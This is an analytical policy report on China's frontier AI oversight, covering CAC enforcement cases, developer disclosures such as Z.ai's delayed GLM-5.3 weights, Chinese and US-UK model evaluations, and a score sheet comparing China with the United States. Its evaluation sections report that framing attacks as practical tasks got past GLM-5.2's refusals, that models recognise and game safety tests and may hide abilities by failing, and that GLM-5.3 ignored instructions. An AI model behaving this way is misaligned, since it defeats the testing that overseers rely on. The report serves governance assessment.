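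A case can rank high on this list and still be irrelevant to frontier safety. One of the best-documented penalties shows only that China's market regulator punishes fraud. The regulator fined Shanghai Shangyun Internet Technology 62,692.70 yuan ($9,034) under the law against unfair competition for running a fake ChatGPT service on the messaging app WeChat. Sia.az's *China fines firms for fake ChatGPT and DeepSeek services* gives the company, the amount and the law.

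### Services launched without filing or assessment

Provincial and city offices publish many of the cases against services that skip the filing procedure. In 2024 the Chongqing office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) named a small studio that ran more than ten websites and offered ChatGPT "without going through a safety assessment". Officials summoned its representatives and ordered them to cut off access at once, as Feng reported in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*. That July, MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* (2024) counted four penalised providers in the city's half-yearly update. Three of them, perhaps including the studio, had offered generative AI services illegally, and one had spread illegal content.

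These cases are strong evidence because they show officials applying the assessment requirement within a year of the Interim Measures taking effect. But the studio was reselling access to an American model, so the order to stop is weak evidence of how the CAC would treat a Chinese developer with a dangerous model of its own.

Officials in Jiangsu were more lenient in 2025. They gave 50 websites and 42 apps that had not completed filing or registration a deadline to do so, according to Zhiqing Rican. In Shanghai, three websites removed their generative AI functions on official orders, then restored them without passing an assessment. The city's CAC office opened penalty cases against them, its first under the Interim Measures. The office was therefore responding to defiance as much as to the original breach. Giving companies a chance to comply is reasonable when the breach is missing paperwork,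 but it would be risky if a model could already help someone build a weapon.

Other Shanghai cases show which harms worried officials. In *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, Li describes several platforms that skipped the assessment and then generated content involving pornography, violence, money laundering and breaches of personal data rights. Officials suspended some services pending a review.

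The CAC published the clearest national case of enforcement on 16 September 2025. A company in Zhejiang ran an app that put users' faces into pictures and videos, without the required security assessment or prominent labels. Merits & Tree lists four sets of rules that the app broke, including the Interim Measures and the 2018 regulation on services that can influence public opinion. The CAC ordered app stores to remove the app. It did not name the company in its notice, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the app came back under another name.

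Most of the other cases Xinhua (新华社, 2025) lists from the same release concern ordinary data protection and network security problems, such as altered web pages and a leak from a medical laboratory.

Before China had any of its three main AI rules, the CAC ordered the removal of several apps accused of "disseminating politically harmful content", including the face-swapping app Reface, according to the South China Morning Post's *Censorship sweep punishes deepfake app Reface and online school Xueersi*. The newer rules give officials a more specific reason to act against such an app, which makes the later case more useful to an assessor, but they do not make face-swapping any more relevant to mass casualties.

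### Two national campaigns

The CAC also runs campaigns in which local offices and platforms spend several months looking for particular kinds of abuse. The 2025 campaign against AI misuse began in late April. In Shanghai it covered six types of violation, including apps that undress people in photographs, cloned faces and voices, and unregistered AI services. By 12 June the city had removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents and penalised more than 1,400 accounts, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). The city had also penalised three services over registration, which may be the three websites in the guide.

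The 2026 campaign was much larger. By early September, authorities across China had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) lists the targets as false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. The published examples included accounts that imitated public figures and sites whose AI agents produced sexually explicit dialogue.

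These totals are good evidence that the CAC can mobilise platforms quickly, but not that it oversees models closely, because authorities removed more than 2,300 items for every website or app they dealt with, and most of those items were presumably posts. If officials had withdrawn a model because it could design a pathogen, the count of 2,400 would have risen by one and nobody outside would have noticed.

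The campaign reached the main developers. The CAC reported that ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had tightened their review of training data and output for their chatbots (Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, respectively). Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo rechecked apps already in their stores. This strengthens the case that the CAC could redirect its powers to catastrophic risks. But the changes followed a campaign about misleading, indecent and infringing content, and outsiders can't verify the CAC's account of them.

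### Penalties for missing labels

Labelling is the best example of a binding technical AI duty that China has enforced against a major company. The labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* reports that by 25 November the CAC had issued warnings and correction orders and had some apps removed from stores. In February 2026, authorities reported that they had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). Some of the accounts had invented events or impersonated public figures.

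On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced action over three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying (CapCut), the character chat app Maoxiang (Catbox) and the image and video generator Jimeng AI (Dreamina). Inspectors had found that none of them labelled AI content effectively. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) lists the rules broken as the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labelling measures. Local offices summoned the operators, issued warnings and ordered them to fix the problem. In a summons of this kind, officials meet managers to tell them what they have done wrong and what they must change.

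It is unclear what consequences this had for ByteDance. Jiang (2026) reports "strict penalties on responsible personnel" in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, while TechNode reports stricter accountability for them. Reuters notes that the CAC gave no details. None of the three mentions a fine or an interruption of service. All three relied on the same CAC statement, so an assessor should count them as one piece of evidence.

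The case still shows that a large developer with good official contacts can receive a public reprimand for breaking a specific AI rule. It also gives a rough idea of how long China takes to move from voluntary guidance to enforcement. TC260 published its labelling guide in August 2023, labelling became mandatory 25 months later, and the action against ByteDance followed eight months after that. The AI Safety Governance Framework is moving more slowly, since more than two years have passed without a binding duty to test for the catastrophic risks it describes.

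### Sorting the cases by harm

Authorities other than the CAC also punish AI companies. The market regulator fined one company 1.2 million yuan (about $170,000) for advertising an unapproved medical device with invented AI characters, including the "56th generation" heir to a traditional remedy. It fined a second company 200,000 yuan for imitating a famous presenter to sell food, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). Merits & Tree reports that police penalised an AI training data supplier for handling facial data without first assessing the effect on privacy.

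Further cases concern content and impersonation. In December 2025, regulators in Chongqing penalised an AI chat site that lacked proper content controls and produced prohibited material, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025). A month earlier, the CAC had pressed platforms to act against impersonation in marketing, which affected more than 11,000 accounts, according to Jiang's *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content* (2025).

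The table groups the cases by the harm that officials were trying to prevent.

| Harm | Cases | Strongest measure reported |
|---|---|---|
| Services that skipped filing or assessment, some with pornography, violence or misused faces | Chongqing, 2024; Jiangsu, Shanghai and Zhejiang, 2025 | Suspension or removal |
| Deception through unlabelled content or impersonation | Apps, November 2025; accounts, 2025 and 2026; ByteDance, April 2026 | Removal from app stores |
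| Consumer fraud | Fake ChatGPT service; two false advertisers | Fine of 1.2 million yuan |
| Prohibited, indecent or harmful content | Chongqing, 2024 and 2025; the 2026 campaign | Removal of content; penalties for providers |
| Misuse of personal data | Training-data supplier, 2025 | Penalty and correction order |
| Biological, chemical or cyber capability, or loss of control | None of these cases | None |

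The table's cases come mainly from notices and news about filing, assessment and labelling, where a penalty for a weapons risk would be less likely to appear. The empty last row therefore doesn't show that no such penalty exists. The table isn't based on a proper search, which would combine Chinese words for penalties and removals (行政处罚, 下架) with those for biological weapons (生物武器), malicious code (恶意代码) and loss of control (失控), repeat the exercise in English, and cover the police and the industry and commerce ministries.

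The enforcement examples closest to frontier risks ended in advice to companies. In September 2025 China's internet emergency centre announced the results of a test in which 559 friendly hackers attacked 15 AI products from ten Chinese developers. They found 281 vulnerabilities, 177 of them specific to large models, and the centre urged companies to strengthen their protection. Merits & Tree mentions no penalties. Not imposing them may be wise, because developers would be less willing to take part if every flaw led to a fine. The test also measured the models' vulnerability to attack rather than their ability to carry out attacks.

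Officials also responded with guidance to OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in early 2026. Cybersecurity authorities issued several warnings, and TC260 then published a 90-page report on agents, proposing eight new standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Some of the measures in the report would limit an agent's autonomy or let people intervene.

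### What silence could mean

If a thorough search found no penalty for a catastrophic risk, at least four explanations would be possible: companies broke no rule on such risks, officials had problems corrected privately before launch, the cases are secret, or no such rule exists.

The absence of public evidence of enforcement is only weak evidence that China isn't quietly enforcing safeguards against weapons risks, and the text of the rules is much more informative. An assessor might start with a 50% chance that quiet enforcement exists. If such enforcement left no public trace 80% of the time, and there were never a trace without it, finding no trace would lower that estimate only to about 44%.

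The text favours the last explanation. GB/T 45654-2025, the standard behind the security assessment, requires no test for dangerous abilities, so a company that files without one has broken no rule. Officials could perhaps rely on Article 4 of the Interim Measures, which bans content that endangers national security. But that would be an improvised use of a broad clause, and a company could not have known which test to run.

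Officials could plausibly be correcting problems in private, because they often have companies retune their chatbots before approving them. But if officials regularly asked about pathogens, some of the many engineers and lawyers involved would probably have mentioned it. The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise in 2024 expected the tests to focus mainly on content.

Secrecy is harder to judge as an explanation for the lack of published cases about weapons. Chinese notices often leave out company names, and officials would have good reason to withhold the details of a model that could help someone make a nerve agent. Hiding every such case completely would be stranger, because published cases deter other companies, and one about weapons would also help China persuade foreign governments that it takes these risks seriously.

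The idea that companies simply behaved well is least convincing for cyber risks. In November 2025, a government-affiliated institute rated two of 15 Chinese code-writing models as high risk, so officials had at least some models to worry about.

Different evidence would support each explanation:

- If the models are safe, outside testers should find that they give little help with weapons, even after someone has removed their refusals.
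- If officials correct problems privately, the CAC could publish the number of applications it has held back for each type of risk, without naming anyone. Failing that, several developers might independently describe the same sort of weapons question.
- If the cases are secret, China could show a few files to foreign assessors in confidence and let them question the people who ran the tests.
- If there is no rule, the current filing form and the official list of test subjects would show it. Every company that has filed has seen at least the form, so this evidence should be the easiest to get.

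An assessor should also watch the AI ethics review measures that the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued in April 2026, because they apply before a project goes ahead. A penalty under them could be the first to concern a model the public has never used.

### The short record of Western frontier laws

The governments that might judge China have had little time to build an enforcement record of their own. New York's and Illinois's laws do not take effect until January 2027, California's has been in force for 11 months, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

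China has had more time to enforce its rules, since the Interim Measures are more than three years old. The press reported the Chongqing penalties about 11 months after the Measures took effect. At that pace, California's first case would be due about now and the EU's in the summer of 2027, so a lack of cases in either place would mean very little today.

American authorities also spend time on ordinary harms. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The order only sought information, so it is weaker evidence of enforcement than a penalty would be. Like the Chinese labelling cases, it had nothing to do with pathogens.

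The absence of publicly reported enforcement is hard to interpret in California too, because incident reports there are confidential. But in China it could be because there is no frontier safety rule to enforce, which isn't the case in California or the EU.

A better comparison is what each authority could do about the same conduct. If a large developer released a new frontier model without checking whether it could help make a biological weapon, the European Commission could fine it for failing to assess a systemic risk. California could seek a penalty if the developer had ignored its own published framework or omitted the required summary of its risk assessments. In China, the CAC could delay a public chatbot based on the model, but no rule there required the developer to make the check.

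If a company launched a chatbot without telling any authority, the CAC could have it removed from app stores, as it did with the face-swapping app. California does not require approval before launch. China therefore deserves more credit for having used its powers, and California and the EU deserve more credit for imposing duties that concern frontier safety harms.

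## Checking what developers do and how their models test

Several American companies were voluntarily testing their models for dangerous abilities before the first frontier laws took effect. Chinese companies were slower. When DeepSeek published the weights of its V3.2 model in late 2025, it documented no safety tests. Critics pointed out that none of China's leading AI companies had published a safety policy, meaning a document that commits a company to look for particular dangerous abilities and explains what it will do if it finds them. An anonymous source claimed that DeepSeek ran such tests privately, but outsiders could not check this. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported research institute rather than one of the leading companies, did have a detailed policy, which it wrote with the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI.

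### What developers now publish

The criticism is now out of date. DeepSeek has had a policy on releases since 3 December 2026, and a week earlier an outside evaluator published a report on one of its models. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek commissioned the work, but Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek did not review or change the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance so that it would not depend on the results.

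These terms are about as good as an assessor could expect from a paid evaluator, although a consultancy that hopes for more commissions has some reason to be tactful. The model's number suggests a version from 13 August, and Z.ai, a rival developer, lists the model's scores beside those of another released later that month. The report therefore seems to have appeared about three months after the model, which is too late to keep a dangerous model from the public, though a late report can still improve the next release.

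Other developers have made narrower changes:

| Developer | What it has made public | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A release policy and a commissioned assessment | Whether outside tests will come before release |
| Z.ai | Cyber test scores and its reasons for delaying GLM-5.3 | How well its safeguards work, and any biology results |
| Moonshot | A statement that it removed cyber data from a model's training | How much hacking ability the model kept |
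| ByteDance | A new safety team and ten vacancies | Whether the team can stop a release |

Thirteen companies have signed joint commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, in addition to the seventeen that signed the broader pledge of December 2024. These pledges are weak evidence until someone checks whether the companies keep them.

### Z.ai and GLM-5.3

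Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, is the best-documented case of a Chinese developer delaying a model because of what it could do. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, released in June, and all the improvements came from further training. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" during this training.

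The ability wasn't entirely an accident. Z.ai had let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments so that it would get better at finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company's own figures show how far it had come, with two leading American models for comparison:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
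|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known vulnerabilities | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: turning a vulnerability into a working attack | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved out of 869, with six hours for each | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was only slightly better than GLM-5.2 at finding flaws but more than twice as good at exploiting them, which matters more to an attacker. Z.ai appears to have reported these figures honestly, since American government testers had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on their own version of ExploitBench, close to Z.ai's 24.4%.

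Z.ai said GLM-5.3's abilities would help defenders but also created "clear dual-use risks", so selected security partners would test it first in controlled settings, according to the announcement quoted in *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Only these partners and verified users could use the most sensitive cyber functions, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Z.ai also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor its work. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in Times Now's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

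Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the company said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment because of the model's advanced cyber abilities. Neither that statement nor the model card includes the results, so outsiders can't tell what Z.ai tested or what result would have made it wait longer. The licence requires a security review only for organisations with annual turnover above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. Small hosting companies need no review, and criminals would ignore the licence.

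Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people changed or used the model after the release. The restrictions therefore lasted two weeks for anyone able to run GLM-5.3 on their own computers. At 753 billion parameters, the model is too big for a home computer, but an attacker can rent suitable hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

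A short delay can still help, because each flaw repaired before the weights come out is one fewer for attackers to use. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for free-software maintainers. But two weeks is not long to repair that many flaws, and the model could still find new ones.

In October the security firm Irregular published its own tests of GLM-5.3. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Irregular benefits commercially from concern about AI attacks, but it also found that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading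 models, which suggests the firm was not trying to cause as much alarm as possible.

There is no public sign that a Chinese regulator was involved in the delay. Z.ai presented it as its own decision, and the press coverage mentions no order, test or approval by a Chinese authority. Officials may still have known about it, since the commerce ministry has discussed limits on advanced models with the company, and any chatbot that Z.ai offers to the mainland public must go through the CAC's filing procedure. An assessor should record the delay as voluntary unless evidence of official involvement appears. It shows that one company could recognise a dangerous ability and slow down, but another company in the same position could have released the weights on the first day without breaking any known Chinese rule on dangerous abilities.

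### Moonshot's cyber limits and ByteDance's new team

Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, took a more ambitious approach two months later. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from training while keeping the model's general coding skills. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the removal covered the text the model learned from and the environments where it practised tasks. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

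Like other filtering of training data, this could still protect people after someone had removed the model's refusals. But hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming. Part of GLM-5.3's cyber ability seems to have come from general training on long software tasks, and Moonshot kept its model's coding skills. Only a test of the finished model, ideally by someone who has tried to retrain it, could show how much cyber ability Moonshot removed.

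Moonshot's stated aim also restricts it very little. The company does not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the best closed American model could break into a hospital's network, releasing a Kimi model that could do the same would not extend the frontier, but it would give that ability to people who can't get access to the American model. The limit also rises as American models improve.

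The announcement came eight days after China proposed export controls on AI for writing malicious code and finding vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have chosen its training data well before the proposal, but it could have anticipated the controls, since officials had met technology companies earlier in the year. It could also have been reacting to foreign test results, which had reflected badly on its previous model in July.

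ByteDance's AI laboratory, Seed, is setting up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness, according to an internal email described in TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* calls it the first such department at a Chinese frontier laboratory. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that the company is looking for ten researchers and promises long-term investment.

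Ten people can run useful tests, but the size of the team matters less than how ByteDance responds to what they find. The department will be a real internal check if its head can delay a model over the product team's objections, and a much weaker one if it only writes reports.

### Tests by Chinese evaluators

The most detailed Chinese figures come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute. It tested 15 coding models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, and rated two of the 15 as high risk. According to Concordia AI's summary of the results, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks and resisted requests to rewrite code maliciously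 only 53.7% of the time.

By publishing these figures, CAICT showed that a Chinese state body is willing to report unflattering results about a severe risk. But the tests date from July 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since.

CAICT has since broadened its tests. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, released in February 2026, added a section on frontier safety that covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But companies choose whether to register for the evaluations, so a developer that expects to do badly can stay away. Those that take part get certificates from CAICT afterwards. ChinAI (2026), a newsletter by the political scientist Jeff Ding, notes that CAICT has mostly published its results without naming the models. This means a foreign assessor can't match most of the bad scores to products. CAICT also has reason to stay on good terms with companies,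 because it belongs to the industry ministry and relies on an industry alliance to recruit participants.

Concordia AI tests models without waiting for developers to register them. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and reports a risk index for each. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that, in the first edition, the highest index had risen over a year by 31% for cyber offence and 38% for biological risks. The report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

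In August, Concordia AI announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold on version 2.0 of the platform, launched on 19 July 2026, and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It isn't clear how much of the rise reflects changes in the models, since a new version may use harder tests or calculate the index differently. An assessor should compare old and new models on the same version before concluding that the danger has multiplied.

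Concordia AI advises companies, takes commissions from at least one developer it monitors, and promotes international cooperation on AI safety. Its advisory work and commissions could make it lenient with Chinese companies. But its reputation abroad depends on results that foreign researchers can believe, and a finding that risks are rising sharply does not make its clients look good.

### Tests by the American and British governments

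The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested GLM-5.2 in the weeks after its release by downloading the weights and running the model on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The assessment found its overall abilities similar to those of an American model released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities equal to those of one released four months earlier.

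GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results in CAISI's tests. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber questions, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks that involved building an attack step by step. To get help with these tasks, an attacker would need only to leave out the malicious explanation.

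GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI measured whether the answers were detailed, not whether they were correct, so some may have been useless to an attacker. The results were more reassuring for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2.

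The comparison was somewhat unequal because CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with the developers' external filters on, as the public uses them, but ran GLM-5.2 without any filters that Z.ai adds to its own service. That would be unfair in a comparison of chatbots, but it is realistic for open weights because the filters don't come with the download. The test may even overstate the strength of GLM-5.2's safeguards, since CAISI did not test a copy with the refusals removed.

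CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as forthcoming, so two foreign governments had evidently finished testing the model's hacking ability before anyone could download it.

In the main exercise, Kimi K3 had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The testers deliberately made the network vulnerable and gave the model initial access. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. Even a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can easily try again.

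Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploit development or offensive operations. If Chinese officials tested the model for the same risk before launch, they either missed this failure or accepted it.

CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the results. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models that recommended building an "American alternative" and warned of a repeat of Huawei's spread through American networks. A finding that Chinese models are unsafe supports that policy. But CAISI described its methods in detail and reported several results in GLM-5.2's favour, and the British institute's participation makes a biased test of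 Kimi K3 less likely. Outsiders can also repeat many of the tests because the weights are public.

All these tests are becoming harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within months Chinese models went from almost never recognising a test to nearly matching American models. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Good results on loss of control are therefore especially doubtful. A successful cyberattack in a test is sounder evidence because a model can't fake a working exploit, though it can still hide the ability by failing.

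### Safety as a compliance duty

Graylin's conversations with staff from Chinese laboratories at the World AI Conference in July 2026 help explain why the record is so uneven. Graylin got the impression that the laboratories treat safety mainly as a compliance matter. They followed the government's rules and already considered them burdensome. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

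Several of them blamed American chip controls, telling Graylin that laboratories short of computing power were more likely to test less thoroughly and that Washington would supply more chips if it really cared about safety. Thorough tests do use a lot of computing power, but the argument is also convenient for companies that want more chips. A laboratory with enough computing power to train a model with trillions of parameters presumably has enough to test its answers to some questions about pathogens.

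These were private conversations at one event, so they are weak evidence about any particular company. They also took place before Z.ai's delay, Moonshot's data removal and ByteDance's new department. The same publication by Graylin and colleagues includes Triolo's more hopeful view that Chinese thinking on safety had developed considerably in a year.

If Graylin is right about the compliance attitude, companies will do what the rules require and little more, so they will neglect weapons tests as long as the filing standard leaves them out. They would probably run those tests if the CAC added them to the standard.

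### What the rules caused

Test results, whether good or bad, do not show what China's rules have achieved. If every Chinese model refused every dangerous question about biology, the rules might be the reason, but so might customers who want safe products or engineers who worry about epidemics. Foreign law could also play a part. The title of DeepSeek's commissioned report contains the EU's legal term "systemic risk", which suggests that the company may have had European regulators in mind. Some refusals could also be copied from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from those models, and a model trained on another model's answers may also learn to refuse the same questions.

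Bad results are just as ambiguous, because a model that performs badly might have performed even worse without the rules. Differences between Chinese companies are particularly poor evidence about regulation. Z.ai and DeepSeek work under the same rules, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. Factors within the companies probably explain most of that gap.

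One result does resemble what the filing system would produce, though this may be a coincidence. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but helped whenever CAISI presented an attack as a practical task. GB/T 45654-2025 tests answers to questions and has no tasks of this kind, so a company that trained its model mainly to pass would get much the same result.

The timing of companies' changes is more informative. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and EU deadlines approached, although these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits. This suggests that frontier laws can change what developers disclose. Chinese developers faced no comparable domestic deadline, yet several changed their practices between August and December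 2026. They may have been responding partly to the draft export controls, to foreign tests, or to the incidents that summer in which American models broke into outside systems.

A change in China's rules would allow a much better comparison. Suppose the CAC began requiring tests for biological weapons risks on a fixed date. An assessor could put the same questions to Chinese models released before and after that date, and to foreign open-weight models of similar ability that the rule did not cover. If refusals of dangerous requests rose from 60% to 85% among the Chinese models and from 60% to 75% among the foreign ones, the estimated effect of the rule would be:

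(85 − 60) − (75 − 60) = 10 percentage points

The Chinese figures alone would have suggested an effect of 25 points. The assessor should also test a risk that the new rule left out, such as help with cyberattacks. If Chinese refusals rose by as much on that risk, the companies had probably become more careful in general. The comparison should also include versions with the refusals removed.

Until the rules change, an assessor could compare models that required filing with similar ones that did not, such as models for business customers or foreign markets. This is less reliable, because a company often builds all of them from the same base model and may train that model to pass the filing tests. Internal records would help show whether filing caused a company's safety testing. If engineers added a biology test after the CAC asked for one, the request probably caused it, whereas a test they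 had been running for a year before filing had some other cause.

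## Choosing between full, partial and conditional recognition

Even with complete evidence about China's rules, a club would have to decide how to weigh their strengths against their weaknesses. The CAC can keep a chatbot offline, but no rule requires anyone to test whether the model could help with a weapon. The decision depends largely on whether the power to block a chatbot can make up for the lack of such a testing requirement.

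### A score sheet for China

The table gives China's regime a score from 0 to 2 on each of the eight criteria for frontier safety oversight. A 2 means the regime largely meets the criterion for the country's strongest models, a 1 means it partly meets the criterion, and a 0 means it does not meet it. Established practice counts as well as written law. A voluntary document counts only if officials use it to apply a binding rule. The scores are this reference's own illustration, and the third column shows the range of scores a reasonable judge could give.

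| Criterion | Score | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards covered | 0 | 0 | No required test for help with weapons or cyberattacks, or for loss of control |
| Models covered | 1 | 1–2 | Public services from any developer, but not internal models or, probably, weights published abroad |
| Stages covered | 1 | 1 | Duties begin before launch but leave out internal use |
| Evidence demanded of developers | 1 | 0–1 | Test results on content and refusals, none on dangerous abilities |
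| Independent checking | 1 | 0–1 | Officials test the chatbot, but there is no public sign that they look for catastrophic risks |
| Power to stop a release | 2 | 1–2 | The CAC can keep a public service offline until it is satisfied |
| Incident reporting | 1 | 0–1 | Deadlines of one to four hours, but only for harm to networks, data and services |
| Enforcement | 1 | 0–1 | Frequent penalties, none known for a catastrophic risk |

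A generous judge could raise the score for models covered to 2, because nearly all the leading developers run public services, while a strict one could lower the score for stopping a release. A company can use a model internally without filing it, so Lawfare is too sweeping when it calls registration "a survival condition" and describes unregistered models as unable to operate legally in China. If that description were accurate, it would justify a 2 for stopping a release.

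### How the decision rule changes the result

China's scores add up to 8 out of 16, an average of 1.0 per criterion. China would just pass if the club required an average of at least 1, but would fail if it required at least 1 on every criterion, because of its score for hazards.

A judge who always chose the bottom of the range would get an average of about 0.4, and one who always chose the top would get about 1.1. Judges could therefore easily disagree about whether China passed the first rule, but they would all agree that it failed the second.

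An average suits qualities that can replace one another, but some of these criteria work more like links in a chain. A regulator has to find a dangerous model before it can stop it:

share of dangerous models stopped = share found × share of those found that the regulator stops

A regulator that finds 80% of dangerous models and stops half of those it finds will stop 40% of all dangerous models. If it finds none, it will stop none, however much power it has to block releases. China's score of 2 for its power to stop a release therefore can't make up for its 0 on hazards.

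The minimum rule is better, but it would be easy to satisfy on paper. If TC260 added 20 questions about pathogens to the filing standard, a judge might raise the hazards score to 1, and China would pass on every criterion. A judge who gave credit for the voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework would reach the same result even if the rules didn't change. A club that used a minimum rule would have to specify what a score of 1 requires.

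### The same sheet for the United States

American oversight combines binding state laws with largely voluntary federal arrangements. Only one of the three state frontier laws, California's, is in force in December 2026.

Hogue-Spears's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* describes three federal steps in June 2026. A presidential order told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give them up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days. Finally, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request and released it broadly about two weeks later, after more testing.

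| Criterion | Score | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards covered | 2 | 1–2 | California names weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but omits cyberattacks that a person closely directs |
| Models covered | 2 | 1–2 | The thresholds reach the leading developers but could miss an efficient newcomer |
| Stages covered | 2 | 1–2 | Duties apply by release, with regular summaries of any assessments of internal use |
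| Evidence demanded of developers | 1 | 1 | Companies describe their assessments, but the law sets no standard for the tests |
| Independent checking | 1 | 0–1 | Federal testing before release, but only with the developer's consent |
| Power to stop a release | 1 | 0–1 | Export controls led to the suspension of two models, but there is no general power to block a release |
| Incident reporting | 1 | 1–2 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; many near misses are exempt |
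| Enforcement | 1 | 1 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, under a law only 11 months old |

The United States gets 11 points, an average of about 1.4, and passes both rules. It has an advantage on the first three criteria because they come partly from California's law. Its possible scores also vary widely, and a judge who chose the lowest ones would get an average of 0.75 and fail it under both rules.

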